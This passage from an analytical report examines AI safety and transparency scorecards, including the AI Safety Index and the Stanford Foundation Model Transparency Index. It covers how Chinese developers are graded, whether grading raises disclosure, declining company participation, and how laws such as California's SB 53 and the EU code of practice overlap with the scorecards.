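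Another reviewer complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and that their focus is "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". The criticism also applies to the index, whose main testing indicator has similarly narrow priorities. A company that tested carefully for harm to suicidal users would get little credit for it under Risk Assessment, although OpenAI and Google face lawsuits over such harm.

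The institute has a good argument for keeping the domain narrow. Companies already have commercial and legal incentives to prevent harms that customers can see, while preventing a rare catastrophe takes deliberate foresight. Still, a C+ for Risk Assessment covers only some of the risks that a typical buyer or regulator has to consider.

eWeek raises a more practical objection, that the grades don't certify how safely a model will perform in use. It considers the index more useful for judging how a supplier governs itself than for ranking products. It advises buyers to ask suppliers for current test results, any independent testing, and explanations of major changes to their safety commitments. This is sensible advice, and it fits the evidence that the panel actually saw.

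### Chinese developers and public documents

National rules require Chinese developers to register their algorithms, assess security before release and keep records of where their training data came from. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. The scorecards mostly grade public documents, and this process produces few of them.

The Future of Life Institute briefed its panel on five kinds of Chinese rules and guidance, from binding national law to political speeches, and on how strongly each affects companies. It acknowledged that the American and Chinese systems are hard to compare. American companies tend to make voluntary promises, while Chinese companies face draft laws and standards that aren't yet in force, and it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to follow the promises or the drafts.

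For some indicators, the staff accepted Chinese law in place of evidence from the company. All three Chinese companies have a "Yes" for watermarking because a national standard requires them to label AI-generated content. Their entries for serious incident reporting list only the national rules that require it, although the staff note that these rules aren't aimed at catastrophic risks.

Western companies didn't get the same treatment. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the European code that Mistral signed has its own reporting deadlines. Reviewers saw both sets of rules at the top of the section, but the staff still wrote in the entries for xAI and Mistral that they had found no information. The approach probably favours the Chinese companies on this indicator.

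All three companies received an F in Risk Assessment because they had no credible assessment. They also had no binding national rule that could help their grades. A Shenzhen regulation requires advance assessment of high-risk AI, but it doesn't apply to any of the three companies' models.

That is a fair description of what they have published, but an outsider can't know whether it also describes what they have done. Their filings may include relevant tests, although the lack of a national rule on frontier risks makes this less likely. The briefing helped reviewers understand why the documents were missing, but not what they would have contained.

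The results don't suggest that nationality alone determines a company's grade. The French company Mistral and the American company xAI both finished below two Chinese companies on each index: Z.ai and Alibaba on the AI Safety Index, and DeepSeek and Alibaba on the Stanford index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that American companies scored slightly higher than others on average, mostly because they disclosed more about how people use their models. SaferAI avoids the problem because none of the twelve companies it grades is Chinese.

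A Chinese company can make its grade more informative by sending information directly to the graders. In 2026, Z.ai told the institute that it had an unpublished strategy for extreme risks and a safety team with more than ten technical staff. It still got an F for Risk Assessment, but readers now know that it had commissioned no outside tests. They can't be sure whether the same is true of DeepSeek or Alibaba.

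## Whether grading makes developers disclose more

Z.ai made facts about its testing public because a grader asked for them. Supporters of scorecards hope that public grades will push developers more generally to publish things they would otherwise keep private. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, expect some of the pressure to come from journalists, customers, investors and lawmakers using the scores to demand more disclosure. Companies can also see from the scorecard's questions exactly what to publish, and employees who already favour openness can cite those questions in internal arguments.

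A rising score is weak evidence that grading makes developers disclose more, because a company may have had other reasons to publish more. Comparing graded companies with similar ungraded ones would give better evidence. Bommasani and colleagues describe such a comparison in facial recognition. Researchers reported in 2018 that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii were much less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. When Raji and Buolamwini (2019) followed up, those three companies had narrowed the gaps considerably. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had gaps about as large as those found at the other three in 2018. This suggests that the publicity mattered, since the whole industry had not improved. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI developers' evaluation reports.

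### What companies published for the 2024 Stanford index

The best evidence that grading increases disclosure comes from the Stanford index's second round, in 2024. Fourteen companies wrote reports for it, and on average they made new information public on 16.6 of the 100 questions. The new information added 14.2 points to the average score, about two thirds of the 21-point rise since 2023.

The eight developers scored in both rounds gained 19 points on average, but the gains varied widely. AI21 Labs gained 50 points, Amazon 29, Anthropic 15, Google 7, Meta 6 and OpenAI 1. Hugging Face gained 32, but its two scores are for models from different research collaborations, so the gain doesn't really show one developer becoming more open.

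The team scored AI21 Labs, Meta and OpenAI on the same model both times, so changes in their scores can't be explained by a newer model coming with better documents. While the grading was under way, AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2, and Aleph Alpha and Stability AI substantially revised theirs. The timing makes it likely that the index prompted these changes. But the three companies that made them weren't developing the most capable models. Meta and OpenAI were, and their scores hardly changed.

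Little of the new information seems to have been about evaluations. The largest share was about the people who label training data, mostly because several companies said they didn't use such workers. A good deal was also about computing power and usage policies. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-generated text because the tool was inaccurate.

Developers gained an average of 1.6 points on the seven questions about risks, but some of those questions only required them to describe or demonstrate risks. Of the 14 companies, 12 described their models' risks, while only five had evaluated unintentional harms and four had evaluated deliberate misuse. Bommasani and colleagues also report very little progress on evaluations of safeguards.

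The 2025 round offers a little more evidence. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* cites earlier research which found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the White House had published nothing about how they protected their model weights. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections. The team, which saw the new disclosures arrive, says some companies made them because of the index. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures don't measure the index's effect.

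Company-written reports helped much less with questions about the model, which include all those on evaluations, than with questions about data and computing power. On 59% of the data and computing questions, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. The same was true of 17% of the questions about the model, or about five of 30. Three of those five concern evaluations: two cover repeating capability and risk tests, and one covers outside evaluation before deployment. Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer earned points on these three.

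Stronger evidence would be a developer citing a scorecard as its reason for changing a system card or safety framework, but companies rarely explain such changes. Some companies told the Stanford team in 2024 that they took part because customers had asked about their transparency. This suggests that scorecards most influence companies whose customers care about transparency. The 2025 results are consistent with this, since the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

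### Fewer companies are taking part

In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies approached for the Stanford index wrote reports, but in 2025 only 7 of 23 did. All seven had also written one the year before. This suggests that grades don't put strong pressure on companies to be open, since such pressure should lead more of them to take part over time.

Some of the fall may be because the team excluded developers with no new model in 2025. But at least four of the seven that dropped out were still eligible: Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Stability AI. Anthropic still discussed its draft score at length with the team.

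One company that declined said its staff were too busy, another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and a third said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell mainly to businesses. IBM also sells mainly to businesses and scored 95 points, so the third reason is hard to accept as a general rule. Being too busy is more believable, since a full report means gathering answers from many teams and clearing them with lawyers. It also suggests that the company didn't expect the lack of a report to harm it much.

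Only five of the nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey. For the first time, xAI was among those that did not. Its D on the institute's previous scorecard evidently didn't persuade it to cooperate, and its grade then fell to an F.

The survey is still somewhat useful, for example for revealing companies' financial ties to their outside testers. But a voluntary survey collects the least information from companies that already publish the least.

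### Do large developers only avoid the bottom?

The Stanford team suggests that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have no reason to aim for a high one. It bases this on the 2025 scores of five Frontier Model Forum members, which were all near the middle. Those companies' scores over three editions are a better test of the idea than a single year's.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
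|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 42 | 19 | 15 |

The five companies' scores have moved much closer together. Amazon had the lowest score of any company in 2023 and rose quickly. Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores of the five that year and now have the lowest. The harder questions in 2025 don't explain the convergence, because the gap between the highest and lowest scores among all the companies grew from 42 points in 2023 to 81 in 2025.

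This roughly fits the team's explanation, but the companies might also have similar scores because they have similar lawyers, competitors and business models. Anthropic and OpenAI do get the same result on 85 of the 100 questions, and Amazon and Google on 82. But Meta matches each of the other four on fewer than 70, so its similar total comes from disclosing different things. The team knows of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' answers.

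xAI is the obvious exception. It builds frontier models and could afford to write a report, but it scored 14 on the Stanford index. The explanation therefore works better for Forum members than for large developers in general. A company can also avoid the bottom by not taking part, as Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple did.

If the team is right, a ranking can push the worst large companies towards the average but won't raise the average. Companies in the middle of the Stanford index are not very open about evaluations. Google and Meta ranked there overall but earned only four and three points, respectively, on the 14 questions about capabilities, risks and mitigations.

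### Other explanations for the changes

In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues compared the eight developers they had graded before with six they had not. The newcomers scored only one point lower on average. The comparison can't isolate the effect of an earlier grade, because the newcomers could read the questions published in 2023 and went through the same reporting process.

Companies also choose whether to take part. Two companies that the team graded in 2023, Cohere and Inflection, declined in 2024. The 19-point average gain therefore leaves them out, and would probably be smaller if they had stayed.

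The Stanford team also changed how it collected answers in 2024 and most of its questions in 2025, so neither the earlier rise in scores nor the later fall is reliable evidence of whether grading makes developers disclose more.

Governments were also asking for more disclosure during these years, so a grader that looked only at what developers published could easily credit its scorecard for changes caused by the law. Voluntary codes from the White House and the G7 called for transparency reports, and the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. Google later added harmful manipulation to its safety framework, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* links this to the EU's code of practice, which names manipulation as a risk. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

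Grading may also affect disclosure by influencing the law. The Stanford team says policymakers drew on its 2023 index for the AI Act's transparency requirements and for a bill in the US Congress. This is the team's own account, but it is plausible, since lawmakers who want to require transparency need a list of things to require. If the account is accurate, comparing companies' scores before and after grading would miss one of the index's larger effects.

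### Points that inform nobody

A company can raise its score without telling outsiders anything useful. In 2024, an answer as vague as "text generation" could earn a point on the Stanford index, and companies averaged 89% on the capability questions. After the team tightened that rule, only 7 of 13 companies earned the point in 2025. The average score across all the capability questions fell to 40%, though the team had also changed other questions in the group.

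The team's general rules were also lenient at first. It usually rounded half-points up, and it gave companies points for explicitly saying they did not share certain information. A clear refusal to publish risk tests is more informative than silence, but it doesn't help anyone judge the model.

Companies could also choose which of their models the team graded in 2024. The team gave them guidance but could not check that they chose their most important model, so a company could have picked its best-documented one instead. This would seriously distort a grade for evaluation disclosure, since the tests of a company's most capable model usually matter most.

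The AI Safety Index gave four companies with no published safety framework some credit in that domain because they had signed safety commitments. One reviewer dismissed those commitments as generic. Signing takes little effort, and outsiders can't learn from it what a company tests for or what result would stop a release.

Longer reports don't necessarily disclose more. Companies wrote more in their 2025 reports to the Stanford team than in earlier years, partly because the team asked for complete answers instead of links. But in some of the extra text, companies only acknowledge that they won't disclose something, as Amazon did for 33 questions.

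Graders can limit these problems by tightening the questions, as the Stanford team did, but companies then can't compare their scores from year to year. Graders could also help by publishing both the total score and the number of points a company earned for information it had not made public before, as the team did in 2024. The second figure is a closer measure of what grading is supposed to achieve.

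### What the law now requires

Several governments now require some of what the scorecards reward. The table covers only the parts that concern evaluations and their results.

| Rule | Date | What developers must publish | What they must give to authorities or auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of its risk assessments | Regular summaries of risk assessments for internal use |
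| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Largely the same as in California | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | A redacted copy of each yearly audit report | Unredacted documents for the auditor |
| EU code of practice | AI Act duties since 2 August 2025, penalties since 2 August 2026 | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risks | The full framework and a report on each covered model |

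SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must explain in their frameworks how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of these risks, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. They may redact information to protect trade secrets, security or public safety.

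New York amended the RAISE Act to follow California's law closely. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the start date. Illinois adds an outside audit.

Signing the EU code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. By the time of the 2025 Stanford index, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer had signed the whole code. xAI had signed part of it, and Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed.

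For models that pose the most serious risks, signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on their evaluations and results, including any available reports from independent outside evaluators. The code also sets standards for how signatories run the tests, including strong elicitation. These requirements are stricter than SB 53's, but most of the detail goes to the regulator. The AI Act itself requires little public transparency from model developers, as *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* points out.

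### What is left for the scorecards

SB 53 overlaps with five of Stanford's 15 evaluation questions: one on risk results at release, two on outside evaluators, one on thresholds and one on protection against theft. The overlap is partial, since a company may summarise how outsiders took part without naming them. The law also overlaps with SaferAI's criteria on thresholds and sharing results, and with the AI Safety Index's indicators on dangerous capability evaluations, external testing and incident reporting.

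In 2025, Google did not earn the point that Stanford's transparency index awarded for publishing risk results when a model is released. California law now requires large developers to publish information about their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. As more companies comply, the point will distinguish less between them and will mainly show that a company obeyed the law.

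But a summary can comply with SB 53 and still be very short. The law doesn't require a developer to publish its prompts, explain its elicitation, measure train-test overlap or say how it counted refusals. A company could report that it tested whether its model would help with biological weapons and found the risk acceptable, without giving readers enough information to judge the test. Scorecards can grade how much a summary explains, a standard that is harder for a regulator to enforce.

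Scorecards can also cover companies and harms that fall outside laws such as SB 53. That law's main duties don't apply to smaller developers, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes most everyday harms. The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers a list of the relevant legal provisions for each domain as background, not as a grading standard. It could also record which of each company's disclosures were legally required and which were voluntary.

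Signatories must now write a detailed report on their evaluations for the EU's AI Office, so they can no longer say they are too busy to prepare one. Graders could ask each company to publish as much of that report as it safely can, and give credit for the evaluation details left in the public version.
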